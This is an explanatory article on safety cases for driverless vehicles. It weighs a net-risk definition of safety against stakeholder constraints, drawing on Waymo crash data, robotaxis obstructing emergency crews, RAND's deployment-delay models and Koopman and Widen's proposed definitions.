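# Safety cases for autonomous systems: meeting stakeholder constraints versus reducing net risk

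## What a safety case is and the two meanings of "safe"

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, and someone who can refuse approval (a regulator, an independent assessor or the organisation's own senior managers) reads it before the system goes into service. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written safety cases for decades. Developers of self-driving vehicles now write them too, and have run into a disagreement about what "safe" means.

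Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own count, its cars had 95% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, or about 3 instead of about 58. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

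Waymo's cars also get in the way of ambulances and fire engines. On 1 March 2026 one blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), and both the company and the ambulance service confirmed it. In late May another partly blocked the route of fire trucks heading to an apartment fire in Dallas, according to local reports cited in Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). In July the US vehicle-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), wrote to the developers of driverless vehicles about a "clear pattern" of such interference. The letter named no company, but NHTSA had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

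Waymo's crash figures are not enough to show whether its fleet is safe, because for this comparison Waymo counts only crashes in which something touched one of its vehicles. The count leaves out a stopped taxi blocking an ambulance, and it would also leave out the death of a patient waiting for that ambulance.

Someone who takes "safe" to mean that fewer people get hurt overall will probably call the vehicles safe, because they avoid many crashes and the proven harm from obstructing emergency crews is slight. A statement in The Texas Tribune (2026) described one blockage as resolved "without a significant impact to patient care". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) says that San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 incidents of robotaxi interference by August 2023, and that nobody had definitively shown that any of them hurt a person. Harm from delay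 is hard to prove, though, since nobody sees what would have happened had the engine come on time. Someone who takes "safe" to include a requirement that vehicles keep out of firefighters' way, however well they do elsewhere, will say they are not safe, and can do so while agreeing with the first person about every fact.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A claim, in a safety case, is a statement that can be true or false and needs support. Evidence is whatever supports it: test results, analyses, records from the road. The argument is the reasoning that joins the two. Here is an invented fragment:

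- Claim: when a fire engine approaches with lights and siren on, the vehicle is out of its path within ten seconds.
- Argument: to get clear, the vehicle has to detect the engine, find a gap and move into it, so trials that exercise all three on streets like those it serves will show whether it can.
- Evidence: the records of 400 such trials, in which the vehicle got clear in time on every occasion.

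Suppose all 400 trials took place in daylight on wide avenues. The records are still accurate, but the argument fails because the claim also covers narrow streets at night, which the trials did not test. Someone could find this gap only because the developer had written the reasoning down. The developer can then run more trials or narrow the claim.

A safety case therefore draws on test reports, but a collection of test reports is not a safety case. Loba, Salem and colleagues (2025) make this point about automated vehicles in *Toward a Harmonized Approach*. Developers cannot specify everything a vehicle will meet on public roads, so their requirements have gaps, and so do the tests based on them. Collecting the documents produced during development is then not enough to justify release. Somebody has to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion, and in what conditions (the "context")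 it does so. They also observe that manufacturers' published safety reports often lack a coherent argument or only imply one. Waymo distinguishes its crash statistics, which it describes as a look back at performance, from its safety case, whose methods it says it uses to judge readiness.

An engineer can tick every box on a checklist and still miss a hazard that nobody listed. A certificate records someone's verdict without the reasons for it, whereas a safety case sets out those reasons so that a sceptical reader can challenge them.

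### From oil platforms to robotaxis

The practice took shape in Britain's high-hazard industries. Its best-known turning point is the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that each offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and Britain made this law in 1992. Until then, operators had mostly followed detailed government rules. Afterwards the operator, who knew the installation best, had to argue that it was safe. As part of the safety case, the operator also had to show that it had an adequate safety management system, meaning the organisation's processes for finding, controlling and reviewing risk over the life of the system.

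Britain's Ministry of Defence applied the same idea to military equipment in the standard Def Stan 00-56, which defines a safety case as covering a system "for a given application in a given operating environment". Koopman and Widen trace the definition in ANSI/UL 4600, the main standard for autonomous vehicles, directly to this one.

Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards body, published UL 4600 in April 2020. It was the car industry's first standard devoted to the safety of fully autonomous vehicles, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. In that article, Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer and the standard's lead technical contributor, describes its purpose: "We're not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case." Developers may use any sensors and software. Most of the 281 pages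 list things to consider, from lightning striking a moving car to black tyre treads lying on fresh black asphalt, but developers need to address only the items that matter for their vehicle. They don't receive a special certificate for conforming. An independent assessor signs off, who may be an employee of the company, though Koopman encourages using an outside firm.

### Risk, and four ways of judging it

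In the automotive standards, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose one kind of event happens once in 100,000 trips and causes a minor injury, which an analyst scores as 1, and another happens once in 10 million trips and kills someone, which the analyst scores as 100. Both risks come to 0.00001 per trip. Someone always has to decide how much each harm counts, and these two risks are equal only because the analyst counted a death as a hundred minor injuries.

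Net risk is the total of these products over all the people and events that a system affects:

net risk = (probability₁ × severity₁) + (probability₂ × severity₂) + …

An estimate of net risk depends heavily on how much the analyst includes. Koopman and Widen give the example of bus and train passengers who switch to robotaxis. Mass transit is much safer than human-driven cars, so if a robotaxi is only as safe as a human-driven car, each passenger who switches takes on more risk. Total harm across all transport can then rise even though the roads are no more dangerous per mile. A count of crashes also doesn't measure net risk, because it leaves out other harm, such as that caused when an ambulance arrives late.

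Positive risk balance is a pass-or-fail criterion based on net risk. An automated vehicle meets it if it causes no more harm overall than comparable human driving, though it is hard to decide what counts as comparable. A German government ethics commission proposed the criterion in a 2017 report alongside other restrictions, including a ban on choosing victims by personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. Waymo's rate of crashes with any reported injury, 0.67 per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, is evidence for a claim of positive risk balance.

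The automotive industry usually defines safety differently, as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is unacceptable in its context by society's moral standards. In practice, manufacturers tend to apply this definition one hazard at a time, and total risk does not have to fall below any set limit. In the United States, one manufacturer programmed its driver-assistance system to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. NHTSA treated this as a safety defect, and the cars were recalled. A study showing that rolling stops prevented rear-end collisions might have lowered the system's estimated net risk, but Koopman and Widen expect that people would still have called the risk unreasonable because the company had automated a breach of traffic law.

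British law adds another test, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company may stop reducing a risk only when the money, time or trouble required by the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. If adding a $50 microphone to each car would halve the number of times a robotaxi fails to notice a siren, the company has to add it. This holds even if its cars already crash less than human drivers, because the test compares what the company has done with what it could still reasonably do.

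### What changes when nobody is driving

Much of an ordinary car's safety depends on the driver, who decides not to set out in thick fog, obeys a police officer's hand signals, or sees smoke a few blocks ahead and takes another road. Engineers could leave these tasks out of their safety arguments because the driver would handle them. ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, also relies on a driver. Engineers using it rate each hazard partly by its "controllability", which is hard to apply when nobody is there to take control.

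An autonomous system also has to take over the human operator's job of enforcing limits. The operational design domain is the set of conditions (roads, weather, speeds) in which a system is designed to work. Traditionally, a safety case covers only those conditions, and a human operator keeps the machine within them, as a pilot does by avoiding storms. A driverless vehicle has to refuse unsuitable trips itself and respond acceptably to heavy rain that wasn't forecast. Recognising that it has left its domain can be harder than stopping. Koopman and Widen point out that if the training data contained too few people in yellow clothing, the software may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as someone directing traffic, or even as a person.

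The vehicle also has to obey laws whose requirements depend on circumstances. In San Francisco, a robotaxi entered a junction on a green light and hit a fire truck that was crossing on red with its siren on. Road rules required the robotaxi to yield despite the green light. A vehicle must also handle events that nobody planned for. In another case, a vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard, struck the person and stopped. The robotaxi had lost track of where the pedestrian was, and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath.

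Many of the fire engines were blocked by driverless cars that had stopped because they could not determine how to proceed. Stopping is the usual response and reduces the chance of a crash, but in a travel lane it can also hold up an emergency crew. The car has done what its designers intended, so it has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. Koopman and Widen argue that definitions centred on crashes and malfunctions were not written with this kind of loss in mind. Remote staff can help move a stuck car, but companies that want to run very large fleets will need to rely on them as little as possible.

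### Two definitions

The disagreement over Waymo's fleet comes down to these:

- Net-risk definition: a system is acceptably safe if it lowers total expected harm, or at least does not raise it. For vehicles the usual form is positive risk balance.
- Constraint definition: a system is acceptably safe if it meets every safety constraint, as shown by a safety case. A safety constraint is a limit that stakeholders impose on risk or on some other aspect of the system, and stakeholders are all those whom the system may harm or who have authority over it.

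A developer who adopts the net-risk definition has to estimate how often its cars delay emergency crews and how much harm the delays cause, then add that harm to the total. A large enough reduction in crashes will outweigh it. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the Governors Highway Safety Association, an organisation of US state road-safety offices, leans toward this definition. Smart Cities Dive reported in July 2026 that he wanted the technology "judged by consistent data collected over millions of miles" and not by reactions to one viral video.

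Under the constraint definition, keeping clear of emergency crews is a separate claim, and avoiding crashes, however many, does not make up for failing it. Reducing total harm can be another constraint. A new California law treats obstructing emergency crews as a separate failure, with a limit that does not depend on an operator's crash record. From 2028, operators can be fined up to $10,000 when their vehicles obstruct emergency responders for more than 30 minutes, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026).

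Companies do not always keep to one definition of "safe". Koopman and Widen say Waymo relies mainly on positive risk balance when it talks to the public about safety, but Waymo (2023) wrote that being safer than human drivers in aggregate "is not sufficient on its own". UL 4600 leaves the definition to whoever writes the safety case.

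## Deciding what "safe" will mean: constraints or lower expected harm

The writer of a safety case has to choose a definition of "safe" before gathering evidence, because evidence that a system meets one definition can be irrelevant to another. The main standards for self-driving vehicles already supply definitions. One case for comparing them is a robotaxi that stops in its lane and delays a fire engine.

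### The definitions in the standards

ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, and counts only physical injury to people as harm. It defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour the designers did not intend. The stopped robotaxi is behaving as its designers intended, so an engineer who follows the standard finds no hazard to analyse. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes a system that carries out its design perfectly will be safe.

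ISO 21448, a companion standard that covers driving behaviour, keeps the same definitions of safety and risk but widens the idea of a hazard by adding "functional insufficiencies", meaning gaps in the specification and limits on what the sensors and software can do. An engineer could now treat the stop as hazardous, perhaps because nobody specified what the car should do when a fire engine comes up behind it. But the standard still assumes that most losses come from crashes and that developers can find enough of the dangerous situations before release. Koopman and Widen doubt the second assumption, because public roads may contain a very large number of hazards, each so rare that testing will miss many of them.

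UL 4600 uses the wider term "loss", which includes damage to property and the environment and injury to animals. It also strongly recommends adding up the risks of the whole vehicle. A developer can therefore count the house that burns down while the fire engine waits as a loss. The developer largely decides how much weight to give that loss, because its own safety case sets the acceptable level of risk.

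A fleet can also meet one of the two conditions, absence of unreasonable risk and positive risk balance, without meeting the other, so a developer who has proved one still has to prove the other. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* describes a hypothetical city in which every car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. Crashes might rise, because most of today's drivers are older and safer, yet a regulator might find no specific defect to recall. That fleet would pass the test of unreasonable risk, as regulators apply it, but fail positive risk balance. A fleet that prevents many crashes but rolls through stop signs would pass positive risk balance but fail the test of unreasonable risk.

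### What Koopman and Widen would change

The definitions that Koopman and Widen proposed in 2024 differ from the existing ones as follows.

| Term | Existing standards | Koopman and Widen | Problem the change addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | UL 4600: good enough to achieve the overall risk set out in the safety case | Meets every safety constraint, as shown by a safety case | A good total can hide a failure that some people would not accept |
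| Safety constraint | No such term | A limit that stakeholders' requirements place on risk or on another aspect of the system | Legal and ethical demands have no clear place in a risk calculation |
| Risk | Probability of harm (or, in UL 4600, of a loss event) combined with severity | Probability of a loss or a pattern of losses, combined with how much the consequences matter to stakeholders | Events that are minor one at a time can form a serious pattern |
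| Loss | ISO 26262: only injury to people, under the name "harm". UL 4600: also property, environment and animals | Any adverse outcome, including damage to the system itself and negative effects on society | A car can cause harm without hitting anything |
| Safety case | UL 4600: an argument that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment | An argument that safety engineering has ensured that the system meets a comprehensive set of constraints | A driverless car must also cope when it leaves the environment its designers planned for |

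The new meaning of "acceptable" matters most because it replaces UL 4600's overall level of risk with a list of criteria. The list can include absence of unreasonable risk, positive risk balance and a ceiling on total risk, so a developer does not have to discard the older criteria. Koopman and Widen advise against using "safe" alone and prefer "acceptably safe" because it raises the question of who has to find the system acceptable.

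Koopman and Widen's new definition of risk is harder to use. Of the 74 incidents that San Francisco's fire department reported, 11 occurred in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Each incident might score low on severity, but Koopman and Widen want analysts to be able to treat the cluster as important in itself. They add that the Tenderloin is one of the country's busiest places for emergency calls, which may account for some of the cluster. Unfair patterns can now enter a safety case twice, once through the "importance" of a risk and again through a constraint on risk transfer. Whoever writes the case should pick one place for them. A constraint is better because readers can see the limit, whereas an importance score would be hidden in a total.

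Koopman and Widen also make two smaller edits. The first replaces UL 4600's "valid" case with a "sound" argument. In logic, an argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, and sound if the premises are also true. The second defines safety engineering as work that continues throughout the system's life and includes feedback from the field, since Koopman and Widen do not expect developers to find every hazard before release.

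Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025), in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving*, agree that safety covers more than crashes, but they argue that existing definitions of risk already allow for this. ISO 31000, a general standard on managing risk, defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and an objective can be almost anything. The technical definition, probability combined with severity, can be just as broad if "harm" includes violating something that stakeholders value, such as mobility or respect for the law. They think the new term "loss" mainly moves the complexity elsewhere, because it describes the effects of harm without specifying what the harm is. In the case of the blocked fire engine, they would presumably ask which value the robotaxi had violated, such as the physical wellbeing of the people in the burning building, and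 treat the public's anger as a result of that violation.

They are right that a careful engineer could do all this with the older vocabulary, but Koopman and Widen expect many users of a standard to be less careful. They argue that a company that mainly wants to comply will read each definition in the least demanding way, so a standard has to state the broad meaning explicitly. Their argument depends on a plausible prediction about how companies will behave.

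The objection also doesn't address the new meaning of "acceptable". Widening "harm" changes what an analyst adds up, but it doesn't settle whether a good total can justify a bad part. Nolte and colleagues say that values have different weights. They want developers to document how they trade one value off against another, such as wellbeing against mobility, whereas Koopman and Widen want to prohibit some of these trade-offs.

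### The two views as formulas

Let x stand for a complete design: the vehicle, its software, and where and when it operates. Let R(x) stand for its net risk, the sum of probability times severity over all harmful events. Someone who holds the net-risk view in its pure form chooses the design with the smallest R(x). Someone who holds the constraint view writes down a measure gⱼ for each constraint j, together with a limit cⱼ, and accepts a design only if

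gⱼ(x) ≤ cⱼ for every j.

Among the designs that pass, the developer may then choose the cheapest, the fastest or the one with the lowest net risk.

Positive risk balance fits this second form, with R(x) as the measure and the net risk of comparable human driving as the limit. A developer who uses it as the only test therefore already has a constraint, and the dispute is over whether to add others that must be met however low R(x) is.

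Adding constraints can lead to more deaths. The extra net harm that people accept to keep a constraint is the lowest R(x) available with it minus the lowest available without it. The example below uses an invented city with two possible fleets.

| | Occupant deaths per year | Pedestrian deaths per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 60 | 8 | 68 |
| Fleet A | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Fleet B | 28 | 7 | 35 |

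Both fleets have a positive risk balance. Minimising net risk means choosing fleet A. If the city insists that pedestrian deaths must not exceed the present 8, fleet A fails and the city has to choose fleet B. Fleet B would result in 5 more deaths a year than fleet A, with 8 more among occupants and 3 fewer among pedestrians. Anyone who counts a pedestrian's death as worse than about 2.7 occupants' deaths (8 divided by 3) would prefer fleet B even without the constraint.

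If the engineers could build a fleet with 20 occupant deaths and 7 pedestrian deaths, the constraint would cause no extra deaths. But if they have only fleet A, and fleet B is years away, the constraint keeps human drivers on the road, and 38 more people die each year (68 minus 30) until fleet B arrives. The number of extra deaths a constraint causes therefore depends heavily on how long developers need to meet it.

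A list of constraints can also be impossible to satisfy. Nolte and colleagues found a near example in Germany's rules for autonomous vehicles. Parts of the rules require that a vehicle not endanger anyone or impair safety or traffic flow. But some risk always remains in traffic, and driving more cautiously to reduce it slows traffic down. Taken literally, these passages would prohibit every vehicle, although others allow a level of risk comparable to that of ordinary traffic.

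### Fewer deaths overall, three times as many pedestrian deaths

Koopman uses a more extreme case to argue that a lower total is not enough. Suppose robotaxis reduce their riders' risk of death to zero but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, and 7,522 pedestrians died in 2022. If the fleet also eliminates every other kind of road death, the figures are:

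| | Human drivers | Hypothetical fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian deaths | 7,522 | 22,566 |
| All other road deaths | 32,478 | 0 |
| Total | 40,000 | 22,566 |

Total deaths fall by 17,434 a year, or about 44%, so the fleet easily achieves a positive risk balance on deaths. But it fails any constraint against transferring risk to pedestrians, because 15,044 more of them die. If the only alternative is human driving, enforcing that constraint would result in 17,434 more deaths a year than deploying the fleet.

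An analyst could keep a single total by giving pedestrian deaths extra weight. Koopman asks whether one should count as two occupant deaths or three. At a weight of two, the fleet's weighted total is still lower than that of human drivers (45,132 against 47,522), but at three it is much higher (67,698 against 55,044). The totals are equal at a weight of about 2.2, and there is no obvious way to choose between two and three. Koopman concludes that the whole approach is wrong because it lets gains in one group's safety outweigh losses in another's. But the constraint also needs a number, because someone has to decide how large an increase in pedestrian deaths is too large.

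The arithmetic is greatly simplified. It combines a rounded annual total with a pedestrian count from a single year, excludes injuries, and holds the amount of travel fixed. "All other road deaths" includes cyclists and motorcyclists, whom safer car cabins would not protect. The arithmetic also treats pedestrians and riders as different people, although most riders walk too. Koopman imagines affluent riders and poorer pedestrians, which makes the transfer look worse than it would if everyone both rode and walked.

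It is also not a forecast. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that a group of doctors and nurses wrote an open letter in May 2026 supporting self-driving vehicles and citing data that showed fewer crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. If those data hold up, the vehicles already meet the risk-transfer constraint, so imposing it now would not reduce their safety benefit.

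### The case for constraints

The pedestrian example relies on the idea that it matters who gets hurt. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) notes that a 2020 European Commission report took the position that no category of road user should face more risk, even if total harm falls. In 2017, the German ethics commission had applied a similar idea to single crashes, rejecting the transfer of harm to people who get no direct benefit from automation. A pedestrian hit by a robotaxi, unlike its passenger, may have neither chosen the trip nor gained from it.

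This is a strong reason to look at groups separately, but an absolute rule against raising any group's risk would go too far. If road users are divided finely enough by age, district and time of day, some group will look worse off by chance alone under almost any fleet. The rule would also reject a fleet that saved 30,000 people and killed one additional cyclist. Koopman's wording is milder, ruling out only a "substantive" increase in risk to an "identifiable" group of road users. That avoids the absurd result, but people must still decide what counts as substantive, and they will probably consider how many lives the fleet would save.

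The legal argument does not depend on who gets hurt. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet that reduces pedestrian deaths by 90%, with every remaining death caused by a vehicle rolling through a stop sign. Pedestrians as a group are far better off, but many people would still object. Courts judge the particular act. Koopman and Widen write that a person who has saved a thousand lives "does not get a coupon for one free homicide", and that 40 years of perfect driving do not excuse running a red light while drunk. American law generally treats a driver who breaks a traffic rule without an excuse as automatically negligent. Koopman and Widen want the same standard for computer drivers, with the manufacturer as the responsible party. They argue that a company that finds a traffic law too strict should lobby to change it.

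However, a court decides who is responsible for a crash that has already happened, while a regulator approving a fleet has to decide about millions of future trips, some of which will certainly go wrong. Governments license human drivers knowing that many of them will be negligent. Koopman and Widen also don't ask for zero negligence, but for a "vanishingly small" amount, so someone has to measure the rate and set a limit. Koopman concedes that it is hard to say how violations should count towards losing a licence when thousands of cars in effect share one driver. The legal argument therefore supports a separate limit on negligent driving but doesn't show how strict it should be.

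Some losses are also hard to include in a net-risk total, for two different reasons. The first is a lack of knowledge. To estimate the harm from blocking a fire engine, an analyst would need to model the fire service, the traffic and the fires. Koopman and Widen say this is usually beyond a vehicle developer's resources, and suggest rules of behaviour instead. For instance, a car could leave the travel lane whenever a fire truck with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software calculates. This constraint is a reasonable shortcut, but it still relies on a rough guess about harm, because nobody would impose it if they thought delaying fire engines was harmless. Better data could justify changing the rule.

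The other reason is that some trade-offs seem wrong whatever the figures. Koopman asks how many fire trucks a robotaxi may block if a rich passenger in a hurry is willing to pay the fines, and better data would not answer that. However, public feeling is an uncertain guide to which trade-offs are wrong in this way. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) observes that society often overvalues the risk of death from a nuclear meltdown and undervalues traffic deaths, and treats this as a reason not to rely on a simple count of lives. But it could equally mean that people judge unfamiliar risks badly.

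Koopman also appeals to "satisficing", an idea that the economist Herbert Simon proposed almost 80 years ago. A decision-maker who satisfices sets a threshold for what is good enough and stops searching once an option passes it. Koopman treats each threshold as a constraint and compares constraints to air and water. A person shut in a room for days needs enough of both, and extra air does not make up for a lack of water.

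Satisficing explains why a developer need not look for the safest conceivable car, but not why there should be several thresholds, since a developer can satisfice on net risk alone by accepting any fleet that is safer overall than human drivers. The comparison with air and water is also weaker than it looks, because air is soon useless without water, whereas the lives that a robotaxi fleet saves in crashes remain saved even if the fleet sometimes blocks a fire engine. The case for several thresholds therefore has to rest on the arguments about fairness, law and pricing.

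Many of Koopman and Widen's arguments are also predictions about what the public will accept. If a fleet saved 30,000 people a year but killed 10,000 schoolchildren by running red lights, Koopman expects the headlines to be about the children. A supporter of the net-risk view can agree and include the harm from a public backlash when calculating net risk. Koopman and Widen need their moral and legal arguments to show that the public would be right to object.

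### What waiting costs

*Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* describes the argument from delay as perhaps the strongest one against research on vehicle ethics: anything that slows automation down harms the people who die in the meantime. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, tried to put numbers on this. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model in which the user enters assumptions about:

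- how much driving would grow without automated vehicles, and how much safer ordinary cars would become
- when automated vehicles arrive, how quickly they spread, and how they change the amount people travel
- how safe they are at first, how quickly they improve, and whether older ones can receive upgrades

The model then estimates annual road deaths with and without automated vehicles. It does not predict which assumptions will turn out to be true.

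RAND's *The Enemy of Good* uses the model to compare two policies. One allows automated vehicles to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waits until they are 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions explored. At best, deaths were about equal under the two policies, and at worst, waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

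RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, vehicles that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020. They are about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of all miles after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators hold the vehicles back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers adopt them faster, so they reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but they save 580,000 lives by 2070, which is 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario.

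An early start matters a great deal even when the first cars are barely better than human drivers, because almost all the benefit comes later. If there are 40,000 road deaths a year and the amount of driving stays fixed, vehicles that are 10% safer and cover 5% of miles save 200 lives a year, while vehicles that are 90% safer and cover 80% of miles save 28,800. A policy that brings those later years forward therefore saves many lives.

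Jonathan Slotkin, a doctor at a trauma centre, makes the same case from present-day data. In NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* (2025), he describes a teenager thrown 30 feet through a windshield and notes that more than 100 people die on American roads every day. "If this was a disease," he says, "we would have declared war." He relies on a Waymo figure, quoted in CleanTechnica's *car crashes are a public health crisis autonomous cars are the cure* (2025), that its cars have 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers. Slotkin co-organised the May 2026 open letter. His *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (July 2026) argues that most people's belief that they drive better than average is slowing a technology that could save tens of thousands of lives a year.

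The net-risk view is most persuasive here. Each person who dies because a safer fleet was deployed late is as real as the pedestrian in Koopman's example, but nobody can identify them, so no one speaks for them when stakeholders set constraints.

One of Koopman and Widen's several replies is that a company could not apply RAND's early-release policy with any confidence, because it could not show that its cars were 10% less deadly than human drivers. Americans drive about 74 million miles for each road death, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed perhaps one to three million miles each. RAND also acknowledged that no accepted method existed for telling when a car had reached a given level of safety.

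Another reply is that constraints don't require perfection. Koopman, in *Safety Is Not Their First Priority*, says it would be hard to justify holding back robotaxis that were 100 times safer than people until they were 1,000 times safer. Once a vehicle meets every stakeholder's threshold, its maker may put profit ahead of some further safety improvements. RAND compared higher and lower thresholds on a single scale, and neither of its two policies involves a fleet that is safer overall but obstructs fire crews. The half-million figure therefore can't be used as the number of lives lost by waiting for vehicles to meet a constraint on blocking fire engines, unless developers would need decades to meet it. If they need six months, the loss is at most the lives the fleet would have saved in that time.

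Kalra herself did not recommend release at the earliest moment. She told RAND that a backlash against a crash by even a fairly safe vehicle could halt the whole industry, and that the right answer probably lies between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". (RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of a self-driving company, and said that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work.) Research by Liu and colleagues, which Koopman and Widen cite, suggests that the public might tolerate vehicles four or five times as safe as human drivers, but would broadly accept them only if they were about a hundred times as safe.

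Waymo's record has since weakened one of RAND's premises. In *The Enemy of Good*, RAND judged it implausible that vehicles would improve quickly without widespread deployment. By June 2026 Waymo had driven less than 0.01% of the miles that Americans drive in a year, and its rate of injury crashes was about 82% below its human benchmark. So on injuries, if not yet on deaths, a small fleet reached the range that RAND called nearly perfect. Waiting for better cars may have done less harm than RAND feared. But holding back today's cars would do more harm than holding back cars that were only 10% safer than human drivers, because a fleet that is 80% safer prevents eight times as much harm per mile.

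The two definitions therefore give the same result in most cases. A fleet that is more dangerous than human drivers fails both, and a fleet that meets every constraint, including positive risk balance, will normally pass both. They give different results for a fleet that saves many lives but breaks a constraint and will take years to fix. Koopman accepts that the public will first embrace vehicles that meet the constraints while perhaps saving somewhat fewer lives, and that developers can reduce deaths further afterwards. Whether that is right depends on how many fewer, so anyone who imposes a constraint has good reason to estimate that number and publish it. A city might accept a six-month delay to keep its fire engines moving, but reconsider if the delay were ten years.

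### Constraints for other complex systems

McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, adopt the constraint view for any complex system, autonomous or not. They work at DNV, a Norwegian company that assesses the safety of ships and industrial equipment. They came to the idea after struggling to write a single assurance case (a safety case that can also cover properties other than safety) for the navigation of an autonomous ferry. The argument needed too many claims with too many connections between them, and the parts' suppliers did not necessarily want to show one another how those parts worked.

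So they divided the argument into "assurance contracts". Each contract pairs a guarantee with the assumptions it depends on, and a component satisfies its contract if the guarantee holds whenever the assumptions do. The contract for the ferry as a whole guarantees a safe minimum distance from obstacles. The motion-planning system's contract includes the same guarantee, and assumes that the system will receive the position and size of every obstacle. The sensing system's contract guarantees this information, under assumptions about what kinds of obstacle occur in those waters.

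An assessor can then examine one contract at a time and ask whether the guarantee could fail even if every assumption were true. The assessor also has to check that each component's guarantees cover what the components relying on it assume. Suppose the sensing system guarantees data on ships and buoys, while the planning system assumes data on everything afloat. The ferry could then hit a kayak even though both components satisfy their contracts.

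McGeorge and Glomsrud apply the same method to robotaxis and fire engines. The fire service needs clear routes, so the city's transport system has to provide them, and each robotaxi has to guarantee that it will stay out of emergency lanes and protect its passengers and the people around it. The method lets a developer trace a demand from the fire service to a particular component and identify who is accountable for it. It does not help anyone decide which constraints are worth imposing, and the ferry project is only one company's experience.

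## Turning stakeholders' demands into constraints that can be tested

A fire chief who tells a robotaxi company to keep its cars out of the way has made a reasonable demand, but an engineer cannot test a car against it. Someone has to decide what counts as "in the way", how quickly a car has to move and how many failures are tolerable. A developer can get from the demand to a testable constraint in four steps:

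1. List everyone whom the system may harm and everyone who has authority over it.
2. List the losses that each of them wants to prevent, including patterns of loss, which people notice only when they look at many events together.
3. Write each demand as a limit on something that the system does or causes.
4. For each limit, fix the measure, the threshold, the exposure (the miles, hours or encounters over which to count) and what counts as a violation.

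Nobody can foresee everything a fleet will do in a city, so developers will leave things off the first two lists and learn from incidents what they missed.

### Learning from incidents

San Francisco's emergency services counted at least 55 cases of robotaxi interference, and the fire department later put the number at 74. Koopman and Widen note that the cars delayed crews and also distracted them from emergencies. Robotaxis caused other problems too. One dragged downed power lines and yellow emergency tape along a street, and a long line of them came to a standstill when a concert away from their street overloaded the mobile phone network.

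A rule against blocking fire engines would cover only part of this demand. The developer also needs constraints on entering emergency scenes, on how often responders have to deal with a stuck car, and on how many cars can get stuck together. For the last of these, Koopman and Widen suggest that a robotaxi should avoid any road where another is already stuck.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit the pedestrian and then pulled over with the person underneath, leaving them pinned almost entirely under the rear of the car. The crash led to the suspension of Cruise's operations.

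The first impact was unusual, but a developer could have written the missing constraint without foreseeing it. According to Koopman and Widen, the company tried to present this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. But people can end up under a car in many ways, and in nearly all of them the car should stay still until someone knows where they are. Pulling over after a crash is normally sensible, so the constraint has to specify when it is not.

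The table gives a bad and a better wording for each case. The figures are invented.

| | Blocked emergency vehicle | Person under the car |
|---|---|---|
| Bad wording | The car shall not interfere unsafely with emergency services | The car shall not drag a pedestrian whom another vehicle has thrown into its path |
| Better wording | When an emergency vehicle with its siren on comes within 100 metres, the car is out of its path within 10 seconds | After touching a person, the car stays still until someone has confirmed that nobody is under it or against it |
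| Measure | Share of encounters in which the car takes longer than 10 seconds | Number of times the car moves before confirmation |
| Threshold | 1 in 1,000 | None in staged trials; in service, a single case triggers an investigation |
| Exposure | All encounters in the past three months, for the city and for each district | Every known or suspected collision with a person |
| Violation | Any encounter over 10 seconds, whoever was to blame | Any movement before confirmation, even if nobody is hurt |

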